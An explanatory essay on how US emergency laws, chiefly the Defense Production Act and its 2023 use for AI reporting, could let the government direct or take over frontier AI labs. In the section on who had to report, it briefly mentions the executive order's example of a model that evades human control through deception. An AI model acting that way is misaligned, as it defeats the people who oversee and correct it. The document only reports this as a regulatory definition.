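# Existing US laws for directing or taking over AI companies in an emergency

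## What are emergency powers, and what would controlling an AI company involve?

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government may use only in a crisis, or may use with fewer conditions during one. In the United States, most come from statutes that Congress passed to deal with wars, embargoes, strikes and shortages. Several are broad enough that an administration could try to apply them to a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones are the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government make a company fill its orders first; the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which covers dealings with a foreign element; the export-control laws; the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951; and a section of the Communications Act of 1934 on the control of networks. Congress wrote none of them with AI companies in mind,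 so most of the legal argument is about how broadly their wording can be read.

### What a government would need to control

A frontier lab is harder to take hold of than a factory, because much of its value has no fixed location.

An AI model is made up of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. A government that wants to use a model therefore needs only a copy of the weights, and the company can keep its own. Stopping a model is harder because the government has to account for every copy, including any on servers that the company rents.

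Running the model also takes compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models. Labs rent much of their compute from cloud companies, so an order about compute may have to go to a cloud company rather than the lab that made the model.

A government with the weights and compute could run a lab's current model. To train the next one, it would also need the source code and the lab's research knowledge, such as which methods the lab tried and dropped. Some of that knowledge is in documents, but some is known only to staff, who can resign. If the researchers left after a seizure, the lab would still have a working model but might struggle to improve it.

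Customer access is probably the easiest thing to change. Most customers send requests to servers and never hold the weights themselves, and the company decides who may send requests and which uses to forbid. A government might want to narrow access, for instance to shut out foreign users, or widen it to allow a military use that the company's terms forbid.

An order can reach into all this to different depths. It helps to separate five degrees of control:

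1. Requiring information. The company must report, say, what it is training, how it guards the weights or what its safety tests found. Otherwise it carries on as before.
2. Putting government work first. The company must accept a government order and fill it ahead of its other customers' orders. Under the Defense Production Act this is a rated order.
3. Restricting release or transfer. The company may not publish, export, sell or share something without permission.
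4. Compelling a particular service. The company must supply something that it does not offer or has refused to offer, such as a model without its usual limits on use.
5. Taking possession. The government holds and runs a facility, usually for a time and with ownership left in private hands (a plant seizure), or takes title to foreign-owned property outright (vesting).

These degrees aren't strictly ordered by severity. A ban on release could harm a lab far more than a priority order would, and an administration that can lawfully block a company's exports can use that power to bargain for a service it can't lawfully compel. The hardest line to draw is between the second degree and the fourth. If a lab sells a model with certain limits built in, and the government orders the same model without them, it isn't obvious whether the government has claimed priority for an existing product or demanded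 a new one.

### How a statutory emergency power works

Congress creates a statutory emergency power by passing a law, which usually sets a condition for using it. Once any such condition is met, the president, or more often a department the president has delegated this power to, can issue an order to the company. The company then either complies or argues in court that the order exceeds the law or violates the Constitution.

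The triggers for these powers vary. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021), a history by Congress's own research staff, distinguishes standby powers, which are unavailable until the president formally declares a national emergency, from permanently available powers, such as those in the Defense Production Act. An administration can issue rated orders to AI companies, restrict their exports or impose secrecy on their patent applications without declaring an emergency, if it makes whatever finding the particular statute requires.

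An emergency declaration can still loosen the limits in a law that doesn't require one. Ben Diamond, a lawyer at the Center for Applied Environmental Law and Policy, gives the example of the Defense Production Act in *One Emergency After Another* (2026). The Act limits how the president may direct investment into domestic industry, but one provision waives those limits during a national emergency. The declaration is the only condition for the waiver. President Trump used the "National Energy Emergency" of January 2025 to invoke it.

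### The National Emergencies Act

Before 1976, a president who declared an emergency made all standby powers available at once, and no procedure existed for ending them. In the early 1970s the Senate set up a committee to study a proclamation that President Truman had issued in December 1950 for the Korean War and that was still in effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee found four such proclamations in force. The oldest dated from Franklin Roosevelt's bank holiday of 1933, and President Nixon had issued another in 1970 to get mail delivered during a postal strike. The committee also counted 470 provisions of federal law that gave the executive extraordinary authority.

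The result was the National Emergencies Act, which President Ford signed on 14 September 1976. The Act regulates procedure but does not define an emergency, an omission that The New Republic has criticized.

The president must first specifically declare the emergency, send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Under the National Emergencies Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, nobody may exercise an emergency power until the president specifies the provisions of law involved. The president can do this in the declaration or in a later executive order, and so may be able to use an existing emergency to invoke a new power. For example, the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a running list from a law and policy institute at New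 York University, records several expansions of the energy emergency, including five Defense Production Act determinations that Trump signed on a single day in April 2026.

An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the ninety days before. Renewal is mostly routine. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in effect, and President Trump last renewed it in November 2025. However, the Brennan Center notes that a second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the notice came late.

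A presidential proclamation or a joint resolution of Congress can end an emergency early. Under the text of the Act in Legislationline's *Statutory Legislative Procedures*, such a resolution gets fifteen days in committee, then a floor vote within three days. The Act also requires each house to "meet to consider a vote" every six months while the emergency lasts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, the House and Senate have read this as allowing a vote, not requiring one. The Act preserves actions already taken and penalties already incurred, even if a resolution succeeds.

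A court ruling created the Act's larger weakness. The Act originally let the two houses end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which the president does not sign. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that such legislative vetoes are unconstitutional. In 1985 Congress substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. According to the Brennan Center's guide to emergency powers, Congress first voted to end an emergency in 2019, over the money that President Trump had redirected to a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the emergency stayed in place.

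About fifty emergencies are now in force, though counts differ. *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, a 2026 Notice & Comment post by the Berkeley law professor Elena Chachko, gives 54, up from 30 in 2013. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives 48. Part of the gap may come from record-keeping, since the Brennan Center's list includes a 1980 Iran order that no president seems ever to have ended or renewed. As of June 2026, that list had 91 declarations, including those that have ended. At least one more has followed, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* of 26 August 2026.

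An emergency declaration makes 137 powers available, according to a commonly used Brennan Center count cited in The New Republic. The center's 2019 guide listed 123. Diamond estimates that nearly 100 provisions carry no meaningful restriction beyond the declaration itself. Many of the powers, such as one concerning garbage disposal at sea, have no conceivable use against a technology company. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) matters most for a frontier lab.

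The emergency declaration is probably the wrong thing for a company to challenge in court. Courts often treat the existence of an emergency as a "political question" that the elected branches should settle. They are much more willing to decide whether a statute grants the power that the president claims. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center notes in The Nation (2026) that the Supreme Court did this in four cases about actions that Trump took under declared emergencies. In each, it ruled that the law he relied on did not give him the power, so it did not have to decide whether the emergency was real. An AI company fighting an emergency order would likely also argue about the wording of the statute.

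### Youngstown and presidential power without a statute

A president might also act without any statute, and the leading case on this concerns a takeover of private industry. In 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 9 April. President Truman believed a stoppage would damage the war effort. He could have ordered the workers back for eighty days under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, but, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains, Congress had passed that law over his veto and it had a reputation as anti-labour. He also chose not to use the statutes that allowed the government to seize plants, whose conditions he had not met.

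Instead, a few hours before the strike was due, Truman directed the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He cited the Constitution and laws in general, and his position as commander in chief. Sawyer told the presidents of the steel companies to stay on as operating managers for the United States, and very little changed on the factory floor. If the government ever took possession of a frontier AI lab, it would have strong reasons to do it the same way, because so much depends on the existing staff.

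The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), less than eight weeks after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president needed authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution to issue such an order. No act authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power for labour disputes when it wrote Taft–Hartley. Black also wrote that the president's command of the armed forces, even with a war in Korea, did not allow him to take private property at home to keep a labour dispute from halting production. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, thought that a president faced with a war, and with military programmes that Congress had ordered, could keep the mills open until Congress decided what to do. Truman had reported the seizure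 to Congress the morning after he ordered it, and Congress had taken no action.

Every justice in the majority in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* wrote an opinion, according to Annenberg Classroom's list, and later courts have relied most on Robert Jackson's concurrence. Jackson sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done. A president has the most power when he acts with Congress's express or implied authorization, because he has his own powers and all that Congress can delegate. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he has only his own constitutional powers, in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome may depend more on events than on abstract legal theory. If he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him such complete authority over the matter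 that Congress may not interfere. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group because Congress had already legislated on when the government may seize plants and Truman had not followed those laws. He was also wary of arguments from necessity and suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", a line that Diamond quotes to criticize present practice.

An administration that gave orders to a frontier lab would cite a statute to place its actions in the first category. The company would answer that the statute doesn't authorize the order, or that the order ignores conditions Congress attached, and either argument would move the case towards the third category. The middle category is the least clear. If a president took a lab's weights on constitutional authority alone, government lawyers could point out that no act of Congress deals with the seizure of model weights,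 and argue that this counts as congressional silence. The company would have a decent reply under *Youngstown*, because Congress has set conditions for seizing private plants, and the majority in 1952 treated laws of that kind as a sign that Congress had not left the president free to act on his own.

### The major questions doctrine

A president who names a statute can still lose in court if its wording is vague. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they read a statute as granting powers of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) to strike down a student-debt programme based on emergency authority. Chachko argues in Notice & Comment that the doctrine is a poor fit for emergency statutes, because almost any response to a real crisis is significant and Congress deliberately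 keeps these laws vague since it can't foresee the crisis. In the tariff ruling of February 2026, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, but only two other justices joined him on that point, short of a majority.

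## Can the government make an AI company put its orders first?

The government can probably make an AI company put its orders first for anything the company already sells. Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 explicitly grants this power, so a company would struggle to argue that Congress didn't intend to grant it. The argument would be stronger if the government ordered something the company doesn't sell, such as a copy of its model weights.

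### What Title I allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in the first months of the Korean War. Section 101, codified as *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the president two powers. Under the priority power, he can require any company he finds capable of performing a contract to accept it and perform it before other work, if he considers the contract necessary or appropriate "to promote the national defense". Under the allocation power, he can distribute "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he thinks the national defense needs. With an allocation order, he can go further than with a priority order and decide what a company may use its own facilities for.

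The Defense Production Act defines "national defense" very broadly. The term covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure and any directly related activity. Critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose loss would badly damage the economy or public health. An administration could easily bring a frontier model under this definition, for instance by ordering access to one to find security holes in the software that runs power grids. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" that lets presidents of both parties subsidize industries they favour. But Congress did much of the expanding itself, adding emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland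 security in 2009.

The Act's priority power excludes employment contracts, so the government can order a service from a lab but can't order a researcher to stay there and provide it. Section 104 rules out wage and price controls unless Congress authorizes them by joint resolution. Under the same section, private companies don't have to help with chemical or biological weapons unless the president or a designated official authorizes the demand.

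Section 101 also requires the president to make two findings before using it to control the "general distribution" of a material in the civilian market: that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that the government can't meet defence needs any other way without disrupting normal distribution enough to cause real hardship. Congress added most of this restriction in 1953, as the Korean War ended. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the findings as a condition for using Title I at all, but the statute requires them only for controlling general distribution in the civilian market. An order that puts the Pentagon ahead of a cloud company's other customers probably doesn't need them, while a national rationing scheme for AI chips would.

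The Act also used to let the government requisition property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let that part expire in 1953, along with the parts on prices and wages, labour disputes and credit. Title I now mainly gives the government the power to buy and to direct.

### Is the Act still in force?

Yes, but only just. Most of the Act is temporary, and as of 5 December 2026 it is due to expire on 11 December.

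Congress has recently been renewing the Defense Production Act for months at a time. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and a funding law revived it in November until 30 January 2026. The annual defence authorization law then extended it to 30 September 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records. The current extension is section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026). The House cleared that law on 1 September and President Trump signed it the next day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

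The same law funds the government until 11 December. As of 30 November, Congress had not agreed on a replacement (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Senator Mike Rounds expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. Congress would probably include an extension of the Defense Production Act in it, as it did in September, but the extension would not be automatic.

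If the Defense Production Act lapsed, agencies could not sign new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. They could arguably still place rated orders under framework contracts that already carried a rating, so a lab with such a contract could keep receiving rated orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that a few provisions have no expiry date, including the protection from liability in section 707 and the voluntary agreements in section 708.

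A pending House bill would extend the Act to September 2031 and narrow Title I, so that the president could use it only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but as of mid-August no senator had introduced a companion, according to the Congressional Research Service. This limit on Title I may not restrain a president much, since he could cite an emergency already in force or declare another. He would still have to show that the order addressed that emergency.

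### How a rated order works

The president has delegated these powers through Executive Order 13603 of 2012. Separate departments handle food, energy, health resources, civil transport and water, and the Commerce Department handles everything else, which would include computing and software. Under a regulation called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, Commerce authorizes the Defense Department and some other agencies to place rated orders for approved programmes. A rated order to an AI lab would therefore most likely come from a Defense Department contracting officer.

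The order looks much like an ordinary purchase order, but it must also carry a priority rating, a specific delivery date (not "as soon as possible"), an authorized signature and a statement that the regulation applies.

An order can be rated DO or DX. A DO order comes ahead of unrated commercial work, and a DX order comes ahead of both. NDIA, a trade association for defence contractors, says that most Defense Department contracts have a DO rating and that the Secretary of Defense gives very few programmes a DX rating. One was the programme for mine-resistant vehicles during the Iraq War.

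The company has fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and ten for a DX order. For emergency-preparedness orders the limit can be as short as six hours. The company must normally accept, and prior commitments to unrated customers are no excuse. It may refuse in a few cases, though Commerce can direct otherwise:

- The buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
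- The company doesn't supply the item, or can't perform the service.
- The company makes the item or performs the service only for its own use, and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the amount or share that it sold.

The company must refuse a delivery date that it can't meet or that would interfere with an earlier order of equal or higher rating. It must then offer the earliest date it can manage.

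The first ground for refusal could matter a lot to AI labs, because their terms usually forbid some uses of their models. When the Pentagon threatened in 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic, the developer of Claude, one issue was whether such limits are terms of sale that the government must accept.

A company that accepts a rated order must reschedule other work, but only as much as needed to deliver on time. It must also pass the rating on to its suppliers. If it needs networking equipment to fill a DX order, it places a DX order with the supplier, who does the same with its own suppliers. This process is less reliable abroad, because a foreign chip factory has no legal duty to obey an American rating.

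Section 707 of U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025) bars liability for damages that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protects the company from claims by customers harmed by its compliance, and gives it a strong reason to obey first and sue later. Section 707 doesn't require the government to cover the company's own losses. Makers of the herbicide Agent Orange produced it under rated orders and later paid to settle veterans' claims. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that section 707 did not entitle them to reimbursement from the government.

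Section 707 also forbids the company to charge the government more, or impose different terms, than it would for a comparable unrated order.

The penalty for wilful disobedience is mild for a frontier lab. Section 103 sets a maximum of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, though general federal sentencing law can raise a company's fine to $200,000, or to twice the gain or loss from the offence. The prison term may worry executives more than the fine. The government can also ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to comply. A company that defied the injunction would be in contempt of court, and its fines could rise until it obeyed.

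### An order for 30,000 accelerators

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. The Defense Department sends it a DX order for 30,000 of them for six months. The company rents out accelerators as its ordinary business, so it can't say that it doesn't supply them. It might respond like this:

| Use | Before the order | During the order |
|---|---:|---:|
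| Idle reserve | 5,000 | 0 |
| Existing DO-rated defence work | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A frontier lab's training run | 45,000 | 35,000 |
| Other commercial customers | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| The company's own research | 15,000 | 0 |
| New DX order | 0 | 30,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The DX order outranks the DO work, but the company has enough unrated capacity to fill the order without disrupting that work. The regulation doesn't rank unrated customers against one another, so the company has some choice about whom to displace. In this example, it gives up its own research and takes 10,000 accelerators from the lab. A training run that needed 90 days on 45,000 accelerators would need about 116 days on 35,000, assuming speed is proportional to the number of chips. The real delay would probably be longer, since the lab would have to reconfigure the run.

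The company could instead protect its own research and take all 25,000 remaining accelerators from the lab, which would stretch the run to more than 200 days if the reduction lasted that long. That would be riskier, because the lab could argue that its loss came from the company's decision to favour itself rather than from complying with the order.

The government pays for what it uses. Thirty thousand accelerators running for 182 days provide about 131 million accelerator-hours. At an assumed market price of $2.50 an hour, the government would pay about $328 million. The cloud company might be better off, because 20,000 of those accelerators were previously unrented. Even if the displaced lab can find 10,000 replacements at $3.50 an hour, it pays about $44 million extra over the six months, and section 707 would normally prevent it from recovering that money from the cloud company.

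This order covers only computing time. It doesn't entitle the Defense Department to the weights or data that the lab keeps on the same company's servers. It can't require named engineers to work on the project, and it doesn't stop the lab from renting accelerators elsewhere.

However, a frontier lab that owns the 100,000 accelerators and uses all of them itself could reject the order on the ground that it provides the service only for its own use. Selling access to a model that runs on the chips isn't quite the same service as renting out the chips, although the government might argue the two are similar. If the lab had rented out 20,000 accelerators in the past two years, it would have to accept an order for at least that many.

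To get around this refusal, the government could try an allocation order. Commerce's regulation allows it to make a company reserve capacity for future rated orders, to cap the amount of a resource that goes to a particular use, or to direct a company to do something or stop doing it. An order of the last kind could in principle forbid a lab to use its accelerators for a training run. Under the regulation, allocation is a fallback for when priority orders aren't enough, and the government has rarely used it since the Cold War. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in April 2020 to restrict exports of masks, gloves and respirators and keep them for domestic use. That is some precedent for using the Act to stop a transaction, but the agency was trying to relieve a shortage. An order to halt AI training for safety reasons would need a different justification.

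### Are model access, training runs and weights covered?

Section 101's priority power applies to "contracts or orders" and doesn't mention materials or services, whereas its allocation power applies only to materials, services and facilities. The definitions of those terms therefore matter most if the government wants to allocate something. They still matter for priority orders, because Commerce's regulation is written in terms of items and services that a company can supply.

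After compute, access to a model is the easiest thing to bring under the Act. The Act defines services to include any effort needed for the use of an industrial resource or a "critical technology item", or for other national defence activities. The president can designate a technology as critical. A lab that sells monthly access to its model would struggle to deny that it provides a service. The allocation power has expressly covered services since Congress added the word in 1991.

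A training run could also count as a service if the lab already trains or adapts models for customers. A Pentagon order for an existing model adapted to military maintenance records would then be an ordinary order with high priority. The government's power to require a new frontier model trained to its own design is more doubtful, because the lab could reply that it has never sold such a model.

Model weights are the hardest case. The Act's definition of "materials" includes products and items of supply, as well as technical information "ancillary to the use" of such things. The government could argue that a trained model is a product, and that the definition doesn't require products to be physical. The lab could answer that the other listed items, such as raw materials, commodities and components, are physical goods, and that the clause on technical information covers things like a machine's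 manual. No court has decided the question.

The government's reading seems plausible to the extent that companies sell software as a product. But even if weights are materials, a lab that sells only access to its models could still refuse an order by arguing that it doesn't supply weights. This defence is much weaker for a lab that has already delivered a copy to a customer's servers, and useless for a model whose weights anyone can download. A court that took the major questions doctrine seriously might also want clearer language from Congress before it let the government use a purchasing law to obtain a company's most valuable secret.

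Calling weights a material would have a drawback for the government too. The restriction on controlling general distribution in the civilian market covers "any material" and doesn't mention services, so an administration that wanted to decide who in the country may use a model would face fewer statutory obstacles if it called model access a service. In practice, the government has been a little more cautious than the text requires. The March 2020 executive order on medical supplies, reprinted in the U.S. Code, made the scarcity findings and counted "applicable services" among the materials whose distribution it controlled.

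### How presidents have used Title I

Most rated orders are routine. The Defense Department places about 300,000 a year by a common estimate, many of them for parts and equipment that would have arrived on time anyway. Suppliers usually comply without a dispute, so courts have had few chances to define the limits of the power.

The best-known recent order came during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 18 March 2020, President Trump delegated the priority and allocation powers over medical resources to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. On 27 March, he told the secretary to use those powers to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators. In April, the department announced a rated contract for 30,000 ventilators at about $489 million.

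General Motors did not make ventilators, so it could have argued that it didn't supply the item. But it was already preparing to build them with Ventec, a specialist firm, and it took the contract. The episode therefore doesn't settle whether the government can force an unwilling company to make a new product.

Rated orders also displaced other customers during the pandemic. In December 2020, the drug company Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its treatment for thyroid eye disease, because its contract manufacturer, Catalent, had to give the capacity to rated vaccine orders. An AI company would be in a similar position if its cloud provider received a large DX order.

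The leading case on liability is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976). Eastern ordered about a hundred jets in the 1960s, and the manufacturer delivered ninety of them an average of about eighty days late. The Vietnam War had created heavy demand for engines and other parts, and the government was pressing suppliers to put military work first. It often used informal phone calls and requests, with formal orders available if needed. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million.

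The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. It held that complying with informal government priorities could excuse a delay, just as complying with a formal order could. If other courts agreed, an official could get much of the effect of a rated order by phoning a cloud company, and the company would have a defence if its customers sued. But the decision doesn't bind courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, so a careful company in that state, where several frontier labs have their headquarters, would ask for the order in writing.

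### Could labs agree to slow down under section 708?

The Act can also help companies to cooperate. Competitors who agree to limit what they develop or sell risk lawsuits and prosecution under antitrust law. Section 708 gives them a defence if they do so under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved. The procedure is demanding:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official with delegated authority, finds that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes.
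2. The sponsoring official gets the Attorney General's approval to consult the companies. The government announces and chairs the meetings, keeps a record of them and normally opens them to interested people, though it can close them to protect secrets.
3. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission, must also find that the government can't reasonably achieve the same purpose with a less anticompetitive agreement, or with none.
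4. The agreement lasts for up to five years and can be renewed. The Attorney General and the commission monitor it in the meantime.

The antitrust defence covers only what the companies do to develop or carry out the agreement. A company has to prove that it followed the rules, and it loses the defence if the other side shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law. Section 708 also provides a defence to breach-of-contract claims when action under the agreement during an emergency was the main cause of the breach.

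Governments have used these agreements to get more supplies or share them out. Shipping companies have agreed to provide vessels in wartime, and in August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up an agreement on making and distributing medical goods. On 11 June 2026, President Trump sent the Secretary of Defense a memorandum about limited industrial capacity and supply chains. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) connects it to the munitions the United States used up in the war with Iran. The finding quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* closely matches the condition for using section 708, so the memorandum seems to have prepared the way for agreements among arms companies rather than compulsory orders to them.

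An agreement among labs on the pace of development would be a new use of the law, but the text may allow it. The agreement has to "help provide for the national defense", and the definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. For example, if several labs had models that were unusually good at breaking into computer systems, they might agree to delay general release for ninety days while power companies and hospitals repaired their software. That purpose would fit the definition well, and the limit on competition would be short and specific.

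A general agreement to train models more slowly would be harder to defend. The Act's stated policy is to ensure that American industry can supply what the national defence needs, and critics would say a slowdown does the opposite. The Attorney General would also have to explain why shared safety tests or security standards, which restrict competition less, wouldn't be enough.

Section 708 also could not bind a foreign competitor or a lab that refused to join. The government might threaten an American holdout with an allocation order on its compute, but it would then need to persuade a court that less AI development promotes the national defence.

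## How was the Defense Production Act used in 2023 to make AI companies report?

President Biden used the Act to demand information from AI companies, not goods or services. On 30 October 2023, he signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce in section 4.2 to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, security measures and safety tests. The legal basis was section 705 of the Act, which the Commerce Department already used to survey industries that matter to the military. Commerce sent AI companies one mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed quarterly reports that September. President Trump revoked the order before the reports became a permanent requirement.

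### Who had to report, and what

The reporting duty applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that learned from broad data and worked in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples included a model that made it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons and one that evaded human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent users from using those abilities.

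The company had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and who held the weights, and how it protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws by acting as attackers would, and what it had done in response.

The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order didn't require them to run such tests, so at first a company that had tested very little would have had little to report.

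Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. This included cloud companies that trained no models of their own.

A separate part of section 4.2 concerned foreign customers who trained large models on American cloud services. Biden based that part on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and an emergency declared in 2015 over cyberattacks.

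### The compute thresholds

A lab can't be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so it is hard to apply a definition based on dangerous abilities in advance. The order therefore set thresholds based on compute, which applied until Commerce wrote its own:

| What the company has | When it must report |
|---|---|
| A model | Training used more than 10²⁶ operations |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | Training used more than 10²³ operations |
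| A computing cluster in one data centre, with networking above 100 gigabits per second | Its theoretical maximum is 10²⁰ operations per second |

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication.

Suppose a lab trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

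6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 10% below the threshold. Suppose the lab then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The order covered any model "trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations, so both stages would probably count and the lab would have to report. The rule Commerce proposed in 2024 was less clear because it applied to a "training run" above the threshold, and the lab could have argued that it had done two smaller runs.

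The lab could also undercount its operations by half. AI chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, which the proposed rule counted as two operations. The rule of thumb above also counts it as two. A lab that counted each step once would get 5.5 × 10²⁵ and think it was well below the threshold.

In the earlier example of the Pentagon's order to a cloud company, the company's 100,000 accelerators would exactly meet the cluster threshold if they were all in one data centre and each could in theory perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running at 40% of its maximum speed, this cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations and 42 minutes to perform 10²³. Many chips run about twice as fast with less precise numbers, and the executive order didn't specify a precision, so a cluster half that size might also have counted.

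In September 2024, Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds, and wrote that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. Compute is a rough measure of danger because, as training methods improve, a lab can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, and a fixed threshold would miss it.

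### What section 705 allows

Section 705, codified in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, gives the president very broad power to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, inspect records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes studying whether American industry can support the national defence.

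Before an inquiry begins, an official must define its scope and purpose, and the government must make sure that it can't get adequate and authoritative data from another responsible agency.

If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, with the same maximum penalty as disobeying a rated order. The pending House bill to extend the Act would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service.

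A company can ask for the information it hands over to be kept confidential. Officials then cannot publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. It's less clear whether Commerce could share a lab's answers with the Pentagon. Until 1992, section 705 contained a paragraph about old price-control records that expressly barred disclosure "to another Federal agency", with some exceptions. The remaining text doesn't contain that phrase, so the government could argue that sharing within the executive branch is allowed.

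Biden's order required companies to report who held their model weights and how they protected them, but not to hand over the weights. A more aggressive administration might argue that section 705 lets it obtain the weights because they are "records" or "property" that it may inspect. But the power to inspect something doesn't obviously include taking a working copy and using it, and a court would probably be suspicious of an information request that gave the government a lab's main product.

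### The survey and the proposed rule

Biden gave Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duty. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. On 29 January, Boak reported that companies would begin giving the government their safety test results (*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, 2024).

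Officials disclosed little about what the companies sent back. In its September 2024 proposed rule, the bureau wrote that it had collected information that met the order's requirements, but it didn't name the companies or describe their answers.

The proposed rule would have replaced the single survey with a continuing duty:

1. Each quarter, a company would tell the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including any that it planned for the next six months.
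2. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
3. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer requests for clarification, though it could ask for more time on the latter.
4. A company with nothing new would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop.

The rule would have covered individuals and universities as well as companies. It would also have changed the definition of a cluster, raising the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. A separate survey would have covered models trained mainly on biological data.

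The questions could also go further than Biden's order, which listed training activities, weights and red-team results. The bureau said the order also covered other information about safety and reliability, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", but section 4.2(a) doesn't include this category. It could cover almost anything a frontier lab does. The bureau might have defended the addition under section 705, but it could not have relied on the order's text.

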